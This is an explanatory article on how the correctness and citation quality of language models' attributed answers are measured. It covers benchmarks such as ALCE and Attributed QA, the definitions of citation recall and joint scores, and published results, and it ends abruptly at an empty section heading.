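# Measuring the correctness and citation quality of attributed answers to factoid, list and ambiguous questions

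## What an attributed answer is and what is scored

An attributed answer is a language model's written reply to a question, with citations linking its statements to specific passages of source material. Bing Chat and Perplexity had made such answers available to the public by 2023. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. Asked when the US broke away from England, the system replies that the country declared independence on July 2, 1776, citing two passages, and that the Treaty of Paris followed on September 3, 1783, citing a third.

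Each sentence of that reply is a statement, and an evaluator checks each statement against its citations. A passage is a short piece of source text, about 100 words in the main benchmarks, cut from a collection such as Wikipedia. Retrieval means searching the collection for passages likely to be relevant to the question.

The first date, July 2, is when the Continental Congress voted for independence. Congress adopted the Declaration two days later, so a reader who expected July 4 could call the answer wrong. That reader could still check whether the two cited passages give July 2 by reading about 200 words, without knowing any history. Evaluators score answer correctness and citation quality separately. Answer correctness is agreement with reference answers, whatever the answer cites, while citation quality is only how well the statements and cited passages fit.

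### Searching before or after writing

In the more common design, the search comes first. A retriever ranks the passages in the collection by the words they share with the question (BM25) or by how close their vectors are to the question's vector (the "dense" retrievers GTR and DPR). Gao and colleagues fetched the top 100 passages for each question. In their basic set-up, they put the first three to five in the prompt, about as many as most models of 2023 could hold, along with two worked examples and an instruction to cite. The model then wrote the answer and citations in one pass. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, call this design retrieve-then-read. Their version of the task requires only a short answer and a single pointer.

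The alternative is to have the model answer closed-book, from what it learned in training, and then search for sources to cite, which is called post-hoc citation. Bohnet and colleagues combine the question and answer into one search query and cite the highest-scoring passage that contains the answer. Gao and colleagues cite, for each statement in the answer, the best match among the 100 passages already retrieved for the question. Post-hoc search can be applied to any model's output, whereas retrieve-then-read systems typically need a good deal of training data and computing. But the collection may not contain a passage that supports what the model wrote. A passage found after the answer was written also cannot have influenced it, whereas a passage in the prompt may have. Whether it did is a separate problem, called faithfulness.

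Terminology varies between papers. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) class 58% of the approaches that draw on outside sources as post-retrieval and 18% as post-generation. In most of the rest, the user supplies the evidence with the question, and in a few the model decides when to search as it writes. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, divide the field by whether the citation appears with the answer or after it.

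"Post-hoc" is also used more broadly, which can mislead. *C²-Cite* (2026) uses the word for methods that trace a finished answer to its sources through the model's internal signals, such as attention patterns. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) start from a question, an answer and a context, and look for the subset of context sentences that fully supports the answer. In that setting, the model may well have had the context as input when it wrote the answer. So calling a citation post-hoc does not by itself mean that the answer was closed-book.

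### Support, and why it is not truth

The standard definition of support comes from "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), a scheme for human raters that Rashkin and colleagues introduced in 2021. The rater judges whether a reader of the source would affirm the sentence "According to the source, *s*", where *s* is the statement being checked. For example, the statement that the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago passes if the cited passage gives that age, but fails if the passage only describes where people have dug up the bones.

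Bohnet and colleagues ask raters whether they can interpret all of the information in the response, and whether the source fully supports all of it. They include the first question because a short answer such as "230 million years ago" makes a claim that a source could support only when the rater reads it with the question it answers. An answer counts as attributable if a majority of its raters say yes to both, and a system's score is the share of test questions for which its answer is attributable.

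A source can support a statement even when the source is wrong. If an old almanac gives the wrong population for a town, it supports a statement that repeats that figure but not one that gives the correct figure. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, a study of automatic methods for checking text against a source, also disregard everything outside the source. They argue that judgments about the world at large vary with the knowledge and beliefs of whoever makes them, while comparing two texts is a better-defined task. Bohnet and colleagues add that readers can look at the source and decide how far to trust it. That is a fair argument, but it leaves readers to judge the source themselves, and a system that draws on a collection full of errors can get a perfect support score while repeating them.

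Human ratings cost money and are hard to reproduce, so most evaluations use an entailment model instead, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. This classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and determines whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One of the examples in *TRUE* is a news item reporting that Phyllis Schlafly had died at her home in Missouri, aged 92. With that item as the premise, "Schlafly died in Missouri" is implied and "Schlafly died at 87" is contradicted. "Schlafly had a law degree" is neutral because that fact, though true, is not in the item.

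To check a citation, an evaluator gives a classifier the cited passage as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. If a statement has several citations, the evaluator joins their passages into one premise. The score is 1 if the premise implies the hypothesis, which counts as support, and 0 if it contradicts the hypothesis or is neutral. AutoAIS is AIS with such a classifier in place of human raters.

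### One answer, many answers, several readings

What counts as a correct answer depends on the type of question, and existing datasets cover a few types. The simplest type has one short answer that a single passage can supply, as with the question about the first dinosaurs. The best-known dataset of such questions is Natural Questions (Kwiatkowski et al., 2019). It consists of real Google search queries, for which annotators marked a short answer and a longer passage, typically a paragraph, that supports it.

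List questions have many answers that are all correct at once. The answers to "Which films have Gong Li as a member of their cast?" include *Farewell My Concubine*, *Mulan* and many others, and they may not all appear in one passage. Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) built *QAMPARI*, a dataset of such questions, most of them from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as links between entities, and the rest from Wikipedia tables. They kept only queries with at least five answers. For the Wikidata queries, they used an entailment model to confirm that some sentence in Wikipedia states each answer. Crowd workers then checked the test answers and rephrased the questions in natural English. The development and test questions have 13 answers on average but a median of 7, because a minority of very long lists raises the average.

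An ambiguous question, by contrast, has several answers because it can be read in several ways, and each answer is correct under one reading. "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two answers because the July Revolution that year replaced Charles X with Louis-Philippe. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that a bare list would not be enough for the person asking, who probably does not know why there are two names. The reference answers in the dataset are therefore paragraphs, which trained annotators wrote to include the short answer for every reading, explain how the answers relate, and be supported by Wikipedia. The dataset leaves out questions with more than six readings because they were too unwieldy to answer in one paragraph.

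A question that looks like a factoid question can be ambiguous. ASQA takes its questions from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which re-examined 14,042 queries from an open-domain version of Natural Questions, where each question was supposed to have a single answer. In the development and test portions, more than half had more than one answer. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has two answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British and American cinemas on 16 November. The ambiguity isn't apparent from the wording, and an annotator finds it only by reading the Wikipedia article. A dataset with one reference date per question would mark one of these two answers wrong.

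### How ALCE is put together

Gao and colleagues combined these materials into ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark that tests retrieving, answering and citing together. They wanted factual questions with fairly long answers that draw on more than one source, so they left out Natural Questions and included QAMPARI and ASQA. The question about American independence belongs to the ASQA part, since it can refer to the declaration or to the treaty. The third set is *ELI5* (2019), by Fan, Jernite and colleagues, which takes its name and its questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It consists of open how and why questions, such as how student loans affect getting a mortgage. Forum users wrote the answers, which average 130 words and contain no short phrase that a scorer could look for.

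According to its paper, ALCE draws 1,000 questions at random from the development portion of each dataset. That number cannot be exact for ASQA, because the table in Stelmakh and colleagues lists only 948 development questions. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) also gives 948 as the size of ALCE's ASQA part.

For ASQA and QAMPARI, systems search a December 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages. For ELI5, they search Sphere, a filtered web crawl with 899 million passages, from which Gao and colleagues removed Reddit pages. Passages in both collections are 100 words long, because a person can check a short passage quickly and more of them fit into a prompt. Commercial systems of the time cited entire web pages. Each sentence of an answer counts as one statement, except in QAMPARI, where each list item does. A statement may have at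 most three citations. Pleasantries such as "I'm happy to help" also count as statements, because nearly every sentence the models wrote contained something that needed a source.

Three kinds of score come out, and ALCE never merges them:

- Fluency, through a measure named MAUVE, which compares generated text with human writing. It serves mainly as a sanity check, and list answers do without it.
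- Correctness, by a different method for each set. For ASQA it is the share of the reference short answers that appear word for word in the text. For QAMPARI it is a comparison of the two lists in both directions. For ELI5 a language model first turned each human answer into three short claims, and the entailment model then checks whether the system's answer implies them. In this last use the generated answer is the premise, the reverse of its role in a citation check.
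- Citation quality, made up of citation recall (the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that count as supporting their statement).

Scoring correctness separately from citation quality guards against a system that copies the first two sentences of its top passage and cites that passage. The citations would look almost flawless, since the passage supports its own text, but the answer might miss most of what the question asked for.

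### Right or wrong, supporting or not

The answer and the citation each get a pass-or-fail verdict, so a statement has four possible outcomes. Suppose the question is when the first Harry Potter film opened in British cinemas, the reference answer is 16 November 2001, and a system produces one of the following statements.

| Answer given | What the cited passage contains | Answer | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
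| 16 November 2001 | the release date, 16 November | right | supporting |
| 16 November 2001 | a description of the cast | right | not supporting |
| 23 November 2001 | a mistaken release date, 23 November | wrong | supporting |
| 23 November 2001 | the release date, 16 November | wrong | not supporting |

In the second row, the answer is true but the reader has no way to confirm it. A closed-book answer with a badly matched post-hoc citation would look like this. The fourth row is less dangerous than it seems, because anyone who opens the passage sees the right date. Only the error in the third row can get past a careful reader, because the cited passage supports the answer.

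A faulty source is only one reason an answer may fall in that third row. The cited passage may instead answer a related question, as when a system gives the date of the London premiere, 4 November, and cites a passage that confirms it. The problem may also lie in the reference answers. Bohnet and colleagues warn that fixed reference answers can undercount good answers when a question allows for diverse replies. In that case, a sound answer with a sound citation is scored as wrong.

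Separate averages do not show how many answers fall into each row. If a system answers 70% of single-answer questions correctly and gives supporting citations for 70% of them, the share of answers that are both correct and supported can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. To find that share, an evaluator has to count the answers that pass both tests.

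## Correct answers and supported answers on single-answer questions

Correctness and support are easiest to compare when a question has one short answer and the system cites one passage. In 2022, Bohnet and colleagues tested about twenty systems for both. Their results still show very clearly that a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

For question *i* of *n*, the system returns an answer *a* and a passage *c*, and the dataset holds a list *Y* of acceptable reference answers. Exact match (EM) is the share of questions where the answer is the same string as one of the references:

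$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i, \qquad e_i = 1 \text{ if } N(a_i) = N(y) \text{ for some } y \in Y_i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

*N* lightly cleans up the text. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of tasks that require looking things up in Wikipedia. It describes the usual version of *N*, which puts both strings in lower case, then removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces.

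In the same notation, the AIS rate is:

$$\mathrm{AIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad h_i = 1 \text{ if a majority of raters find } a_i \text{ attributable to } c_i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The EM formula does not include the cited passage, so swapping one passage for another cannot change EM. Mistakes in the reference answers cannot change the AIS rate because its formula does not use them.

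### The Attributed QA experiments

Bohnet and colleagues used the short-answer questions from the Natural Questions validation set. Systems could cite any paragraph from a Wikipedia snapshot of 13 October 2021. Five trained raters judged each answer on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, so the AIS rates have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The remaining comparisons use AutoAIS, whose scores closely tracked the raters' judgments when averaged over a whole system.

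The retrieve-then-read systems used a reader with 3 billion parameters, trained on Natural Questions. In the post-hoc systems, the answers came from Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, which first saw 64 example questions with answers. A low-resource version of this design used keyword search and 64 random examples, so it needed almost no training data. In a third design, PaLM wrote both the answer and the address of a Wikipedia page from memory, and keyword search picked a paragraph from that page. These are the best systems of each kind, by AIS rate:

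| Design (2022) | EM | AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 41.1 | 65.5 |
| Post-hoc, dense search | 49.5 | 55.6 |
| Post-hoc, low-resource | 39.5 | 48.6 |
| Page address from memory | 50.1 | 46.0 |

The system with the highest exact match has the lowest AIS rate. But these systems differ in many ways, so the table cannot show why. Comparing systems that differ in a single setting is a better way to find the reason.

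RTR-3 and RTR-4 are two retrieve-then-read systems. Both fetch 50 passages by keyword search and give all 50 to the same reader, so they produce the same answers and have the same exact match, 45.6. RTR-3 then cites whichever passage the search ranked first. RTR-4 cites the highest-ranked passage that contains the answer string. AutoAIS is 16.1 for RTR-3 and 42.9 for RTR-4. Bohnet and colleagues made the same change with two better retrievers, GTR as released and GTR after further training on Natural Questions:

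| Retriever | EM | AutoAIS, citing the top passage | AutoAIS, citing the top passage that contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (RTR-3, RTR-4) | 45.6 | 16.1 | 42.9 |
| GTR as released (RTR-7, RTR-8) | 52.9 | 41.9 | 59.3 |
| GTR, further trained (RTR-11, RTR-12) | 53.3 | 50.1 | 64.1 |

The gain shrinks from 27 points to 14 as the retriever improves, presumably because a better retriever more often ranks a supporting passage first anyway.

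Exact match can also fall without a measurable fall in AIS. RTR-12 reads 50 passages before answering, while RTR-10 reads only the top one and cites it. RTR-10's exact match is 12 points lower (41.1 against 53.3), but its AIS rate is slightly higher (65.5 against 63.3). The 2.2-point difference in AIS could be chance, so the safe conclusion is that RTR-10 lost considerable accuracy without losing measurable support. A model given only one passage tends to take its answer from that passage, which then supports the answer even if a lower-ranked passage contains a better one.

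With all three retrievers, readers that answered from a single passage had lower exact match but higher AutoAIS if they had been trained on 50 passages at a time rather than one. With BM25, for example, the reader trained on 50 passages scored 20.2 on exact match and 23.7 on AutoAIS, while the reader trained on one scored 27.7 and 16.6. This may be because a single training passage often lacks the answer, so the reader learns to guess from memory, and some of its guesses match the reference without being supported by the passage.

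In the post-hoc systems, choosing the 64 examples for their similarity to the test question, instead of at random, raised exact match from 39.5 to 49.5. The AIS rate rose by only 0.5 to 3.7 points, depending on the search method. Similar examples may simply have helped PaLM match how Natural Questions words its answers, for instance whether a date includes the day, which would raise exact match but give raters no reason to mark more answers as supported.

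Bohnet and colleagues report a correlation of 0.45 between exact match and the AIS rate across systems. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation between the two scores, and 0 would mean no linear relation. I would not rely on the exact figure.

The ablation tables give both scores for 16 systems. The correlation between the scores is about 0.68, but it drops to 0.25 without the weakest system. The eight post-hoc systems also have only two distinct exact-match values, because changing the search does not change the answers.

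### Why the two scores disagree

Bohnet and colleagues read through cases where raters accepted an answer that exact match had failed, and found three main causes.

- **Inexact strings.** Asked who voices Marge on *The Simpsons*, a system answered "Julie Kavner". The only reference was "Julie Deborah Kavner".
- **Stale references.** Asked when Clemson last won the national championship, a system answered 2018 and cited a paragraph listing wins in 2016 and 2018. The reference, written earlier, was 2016.
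- **Several valid answers.** Asked where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from, a system answered China, and its passage mentions "tea from China". The references were England and the East India Company.

They do not say how common each cause is, which matters because the remedies differ. Inexact strings are the easiest to fix. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) uses an entailment model to check whether the response implies the reference answer, instead of searching the response for the reference string. This change cut wrongly failed answers by 25% and wrongly passed ones by 45%. An entailment model would probably pass "Julie Kavner", but it cannot help with Clemson, where the reference is out of date.

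To handle stale references, the dataset has to record when its answers were true. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 123 financial research questions, stores a cutoff date with each time-sensitive reference answer, along with acceptable alternative sources and definitions. One question requires a figure from the latest data available "as of June 30, 2026".

A faulty source, like the almanac with the wrong population, has the same effect, except that here the answer is wrong and should fail exact match. An answer can also match the reference while its citation fails, typically because the model had already learned the answer. In *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, models learn document titles during training and cite them without searching. Asked when Copenhagen's last basketball game of the 2023 season took place, one model gave the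 correct date, 19 May, but cited the general Wikipedia article on Copenhagen, which does not contain the date.

The same paper reports a more extreme case, in which GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for accuracy and 0.0 for citation precision on short questions about scientific papers. The zero is partly due to the test, which required the model to recall the title of one particular paper without special training in doing so. Still, readers could not have inferred the poor citation precision from the accuracy score alone.

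Huang and colleagues score the citations in these short answers by comparing the cited title with a single reference document, so their citation scores have a weakness much like that of exact match. To see how much this mattered, they had GPT-4.1 check the output of their best 7-billion-parameter model on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented documents. In 7% of examples, the model cited a document that supported its answer but was not the reference one, so the scorer wrongly marked the citation as bad. In another 6.2%, the model cited the right document but gave a wrong answer.

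Long documents make scoring harder because they often state the same fact more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) re-scores 91 published sets of system outputs on 200 questions, giving credit for citations to any place that states the fact. Of the valid citations that the original scoring had counted as wrong, at least 63% pointed to a different kind of evidence from the reference, such as an image instead of text.

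### One joint score or two separate ones

The joint rate is the share of questions where the answer is right and the passage supports it:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i h_i, \qquad \max(0,\ \mathrm{EM} + \mathrm{AIS} - 1) \le J \le \min(\mathrm{EM},\ \mathrm{AIS})$$

The limits on the right are usually far apart. RTR-12 has an exact match of about 53% and an AIS rate of about 63%. Here are three ways in which 100 questions could produce those two averages:

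| | Right and supported | Right only | Supported only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible overlap | 16 | 37 | 47 | 0 |
| No relation between the two | 33 | 20 | 30 | 17 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 53 | 0 | 10 | 37 |

Bohnet and colleagues do not report which of these is closest, but anyone could work it out from the answers and ratings they released. Petroni and colleagues did report a joint score in *KILT* (2020), where an exact match earns a point only if the system also ranks a complete set of reference Wikipedia pages at the top. On Natural Questions, a system called RAG had an exact-match score of 44.39, put the right page first for 59.49% of questions, and had a joint score of 32.69. Based on the first two averages alone, the joint score could have been anywhere from 4 to 44.

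The joint score also reversed the ranking of two systems. The retriever DPR paired with the language model BART beat DPR paired with BERT on exact match, 41.27 to 38.64, but lost on the joint score, 30.06 to 31.99. However, *KILT* only checks whether the system found the right page, not whether any passage on that page supports the system's answer.

Gaps are larger on recent benchmarks. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 1,897 questions about PDF documents that average 41 pages, and the model must mark the region of the page that supports its answer. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 5. A response passes the joint test if its answer rates at least 4 and its evidence either rates at least 4 for relevance or covers at least 60% of the crucial regions. GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus have almost the same answer scores (the average rating, rescaled to 100) at 87.1,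 86.1 and 85.9, but their joint scores are 59.0, 76.0 and 17.5.

Ma and colleagues sorted the weaker models' failures and found that 35% to 52% were citations to the wrong page or the wrong element, while only 1% to 5% were imprecise boxes. The gap between the two scores is not the share of right answers with bad citations, because one score is an average rating and the other is a pass rate.

*FinFIRST* found that 15 models gave 1,150 correct answers in total, of which 201 (17.5%) lacked part of the evidence that the experts' marking scheme required. The rate ranged from 8.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol to 34.6% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. Requiring complete evidence can also change the order of systems. Kimi-K3 gave more correct answers than Qwen3.8-Flash (89 to 84), but fewer with complete evidence (70 to 73). Complete evidence is a stricter requirement than support. *DuSE-Bench* (2026), which tests questions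 about conversations and documents together, reports an even higher share of correct responses that left some of the needed evidence uncited, at 82% to 89%. Many of those responses may still have cited something useful.

The main argument for a joint score is that a right answer without support may be luck. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tests this with 64 cases in which a model needed to look something up. In 21 of them the model answered without the evidence, and 11 of those answers happened to be right. Accuracy was 54 out of 64, but only 43 answers were both right and supported. When a control program made the model fetch the missing evidence, all 64 answers were both right and supported.

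A system can also easily score well on support alone, either by copying a passage or by giving a short, evasive reply that stays close to its source but says little of use. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) therefore disqualifies responses that do not properly address the request, however well the source supports them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps this rule and counts such responses as inaccurate.

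There are also good reasons to keep the scores separate. A joint failure does not show what to repair. A system that finds the right passage but misreads it needs a better reader, while one that answers from memory and cites a poor match needs a better search. A joint score also has the faults of both its parts. One based on exact match would reject the Kavner, Clemson and Boston answers, which raters accepted, and one based on a single reference document would reject the 7% of good citations in *Cite Pretrain*.

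Joint scores from different benchmarks are also hard to compare because benchmarks can define "joint" differently. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026) requires an exact match, retrieval of all the necessary evidence, at least one citation to something retrieved, and correctly formatted tool calls. A system could meet all these conditions while citing a retrieved document that does not support its answer.

For single-answer questions, one could even argue for dropping the reference answers. Raters judge the answer together with the question, so an attributable answer is one that answers the question according to the passage. If the passage is reliable and the question has only one reading, that answer is correct. Bohnet and colleagues lean toward this view, treating human AIS ratings as the final measure and including exact match for comparison with earlier work. The argument depends on the quality of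 the collection, so it is more convincing for Wikipedia than for the open web, where *FinFIRST* needs separate marks for whether a source is authoritative and up to date.

The joint rate requires no further judging once each question has both verdicts, so it makes sense to report it next to its parts. *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026), a test on satellite and aerial images, reports four figures: answer accuracy, support among all answers, support among correct answers, and the share of answers that are both correct and supported. On any one set of questions, the last figure equals accuracy multiplied by support among correct answers, but readers need to check that the figures cover the same set. In this benchmark, accuracy covers all 15,027 questions, but the support and joint figures leave out 5,328 whose correct answer is "no",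 because an image without the object has no region to cite.

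## Citation recall: whether each statement is supported by what it cites

An answer of several sentences needs several verdicts on support, because each sentence makes its own claims and carries its own citations. Citation recall turns those verdicts into one number, the share of statements that their citations fully support. Gao and colleagues calculate it for ALCE in five steps:

1. Split the answer into statements, normally one per sentence.
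2. For each statement, join all the passages it cites, with their titles, into one text.
3. Ask the entailment model whether that text implies the statement.
4. Score the statement 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A statement without a citation scores 0 automatically.
5. Average the scores.

For an answer with *n* statements, where statement *s* cites the set of passages *C* and *φ* is the output of the entailment model (1 or 0), the formula is:

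$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad r_i = 1 \text{ if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i),\, s_i) = 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a system answers the question about the ruler of France in 1830 with these three sentences:

| Sentence | Cites | What the cited text contains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles X, who came to the throne in 1824, lost it in the July Revolution of 1830. | A and B | A gives the year he became king, B describes his overthrow | 1 |
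| Louis-Philippe succeeded him. | C | Louis-Philippe's years in exile | 0 |
| Louis-Philippe reigned until 1848. | nothing | | 0 |

Citation recall is 1/3, although all three sentences are true. Neither of the passages cited for the first sentence supports it alone, so it passes only because the evaluator joins them. The third sentence would score 0 even if an uncited passage in the prompt gave the year 1848.

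Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CiteEval* that ALCE checks each statement by itself, so the entailment model has to judge the second sentence, "Louis-Philippe succeeded him", without knowing who "him" is. Human raters can avoid this problem. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had annotators judge each statement in the context of the question and the whole response.

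Papers differ in how they average citation recall. ALCE averages the statements within each response first, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* instead pools all the statements in the dataset. If one answer has a single supported statement and another has nine unsupported ones, the first method gives 50% and the second 10%. Schreieder and colleagues also list a variant that weights each sentence by its number of words.

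### The denominator is what the system said

Recall usually means how much of the relevant material a system found, and answer recall follows that usage by dividing by the number of reference answers. Citation recall divides by the number of statements in the system's answer, so it doesn't measure completeness, though its name can suggest that it does. If the system had stopped after its first sentence about France, its citation recall would be 100%, but the answer would have omitted that Louis-Philippe also ruled in 1830.

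Suppose *m* of an answer's *n* statements are fully supported by their citations, so its score is *m*/*n*. Deleting an unsupported statement changes the score to *m*/(*n* − 1), which is higher as long as *m* is above zero. Adding a supported statement, even an irrelevant one, changes it to (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1), which is higher unless the score was already perfect. A system can therefore raise its score by leaving out unsupported statements or by padding the answer with sentences copied from a source.

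Gao and colleagues tested the copying shortcut on ASQA. One fake system returned the top retrieved passage as its answer and cited that passage. Another returned only the passage's first two sentences. The table compares them with ChatGPT, which wrote its answers from five passages:

| Answer (ASQA, 2023) | Citation recall | Answer recall | Fluency (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 73.6 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
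| Whole top passage | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| First two sentences of top passage | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

The copied answers presumably fall about a point short of full citation recall because the entailment model makes errors. Copying only two sentences is easy to detect from answer recall, since those answers contained less than half as many of the reference answers as ChatGPT's did. Copying the whole passage is much harder to detect this way, because its answer recall is only five points below ChatGPT's. It can instead be detected from its low fluency score, which results from the passage being much longer than a typical human answer.

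Real systems can also gain citation recall without becoming more correct. On ELI5, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised average citation recall from 51.1 to 69.3, while correctness fell slightly, from 12.0 to 11.4. When ChatGPT instead answered without retrieved passages and citations were added afterwards, correctness was higher than with retrieved passages (18.6 against 12.0), but citation recall was much lower (15.5 against 51.1).

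A correctness score fills the gap because its denominator is what the system should have said. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a track for answers written from retrieved passages. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe how the track measures completeness separately from support. Evaluators extract key pieces of information, called nuggets, from the relevant documents and mark as vital those that a good answer must contain. The completeness score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully covers.

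Coverage scores have the opposite weakness, since a longer answer has more chances to cover a nugget. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), a report by one of the participating teams, found signs that the automated coverage scoring favoured longer responses and did not penalise wordiness. The evidence is only suggestive, because the systems that wrote longer answers also differed in other ways, but it is a good reason to read coverage and citation recall together. Cutting an answer down to its best-supported sentence raises citation recall but lowers coverage, while adding unsupported material can raise coverage but lower citation recall.

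### Which statements need a citation

ALCE averages citation recall over every sentence. Liu and colleagues, who audited four commercial search engines, include every statement about the external world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". They argue that generated statements may be wrong, and that what seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Before scoring, their annotators removed only a few kinds of sentence, such as the system's remarks about itself ("As a language model, I do not have the ability to ban books") and questions to the user.

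*On the Capacity of Citation Generation* is more lenient and would exempt common knowledge, such as "Humans can walk but cannot fly", and transitions, such as "Next, I will answer the question from the following aspects", from needing citations. To do this automatically, it leaves out any uncited statement that the retrieved passages, joined together, do not imply. On WebGLM-QA, a set of questions with long answers and web references, this raised GPT-3.5's citation recall from 74.2 to 78.3. Since every excluded statement would have scored 0, the rise means the rule removed about 5% of the statements. On ASQA, recall rose by only 1.4 points.

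This rule can penalize an uncited fact more than an uncited invention, because it tests whether the passages contain a statement, not whether the statement is obvious. In the French example, suppose a passage in the prompt says that Louis-Philippe reigned until 1848. The uncited third sentence then stays in the average, and citation recall is 1/3. If the system had written 1900 instead, no passage would imply the sentence, so the rule would remove it and citation recall would rise to 1/2.

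*CiteEval* has human annotators decide where each statement came from. In 1,200 responses by four models, they traced 87.0% of statements to the retrieved passages. Another 9.3% followed from earlier parts of the response, for example a sum of figures already given. A further 3.1% came from the model's own knowledge, and 0.6% repeated the user's question. Only statements from the retrieved passages need citations under this scheme, so the score excludes the remaining statements, about 13%.

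This makes sense for arithmetic and repeated questions, but it is harder to defend for facts the model remembered. In one example from *CiteEval*, a response gives the molecular formula of phenol, but the retrieved passages contain only the molar mass. It seems unfair to blame the model for not citing a passage when none supported the formula, but the reader still has no source for it. Liu and colleagues would count the statement as a failure because they measure what a reader can check. *CiteEval* leaves it out because it measures how well the model cited the material it had. Both are reasonable to measure, but anyone reporting a score should make clear which one it measures.

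Some measures give full marks to statements that need no citation, instead of leaving them out. For an answer with one supported statement, one unsupported statement and one greeting, citation recall is 33% if the greeting scores 0, 50% if it is left out, and 67% if it earns full marks. Xu and colleagues suspect that giving full marks to such statements explains why LongCite, a pair of models trained to cite, had beaten commercial models in its developers' own tests. LongCite writes about nine statements per response, which gives it many chances to earn marks for statements that need no citation.

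Excluding all uncited statements from the score can change the ranking too. Xu and colleagues rate citations from 1 to 5, a finer scale than ALCE's, and convert the average to a score between 0 and 1. When uncited statements that need a citation count against the system, Llama-3-70b scores 0.909 and GPT-4o scores 0.898. When only cited statements count, GPT-4o leads with 0.949 to Llama-3-70b's 0.926. The 8-billion-parameter LongCite model rises from 0.559 to 0.846 under the second method because it leaves 45% of its statements uncited. Scoring only cited statements matches what readers notice on the screen, but it lets a system avoid losing points by not citing its weakest claims.

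### Whole sentences or single claims

A sentence can contain several claims with different sources. Liu and colleagues give the example "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", with one citation after "glass" and another after "plastic", and leave the problem to future work. ALCE joins the two cited passages and tests whether together they support the whole sentence, so it would pass the sentence even if the citations were swapped.

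*ALiiCE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests each claim in a sentence against its own citation. Its program first builds a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. It then finds the word next to each citation marker and the point where those words' branches meet. To extract the claim for each citation, it removes the part of the tree that belongs only to the other citation. For example, a sentence with separate citations for glass and plastic becomes two claims, "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic". Each claim scores 1 if its cited passages imply it, and citation recall is the average over claims.

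In principle, this could raise or lower the score. A sentence with one supported claim and one unsupported claim scores 0 as a whole but 1/2 when split. In practice, the scores fell. These are the results for answers with citations inside sentences, written from five passages:

| Model and dataset | Citation recall, whole sentences (ALCE) | Citation recall, single claims (ALiiCE) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ASQA | 80.4 | 75.4 |
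| GPT-4, ASQA | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, ASQA | 60.3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3.5, ELI5 | 48.1 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4, ELI5 | 44.6 | 40.5 |

Splitting a sentence into claims and testing them one at a time also keeps the entailment model's input shorter. The joined passages for a sentence with many citations can be too long for the model to process in full, so it may miss the evidence.

The parser makes mistakes. For example, it turned part of a sentence about fetal death into "Other radiological signs of fetal death include gas Deuel's halo sign". But cleaning up the extracted claims with GPT-3.5 changed the verdict for only 5 of 1,935 claims from ASQA and 32 of 3,923 from ELI5. A greater limitation is that *ALiiCE* splits a sentence only where the citations are in different places, so a sentence that makes two claims and has all its citations at the end remains a single unit. The models tested usually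 placed their citations this way. With one set-up of GPT-3.5, only 8% of ELI5 answers had citations that *ALiiCE* could separate.

### All-or-nothing or half credit

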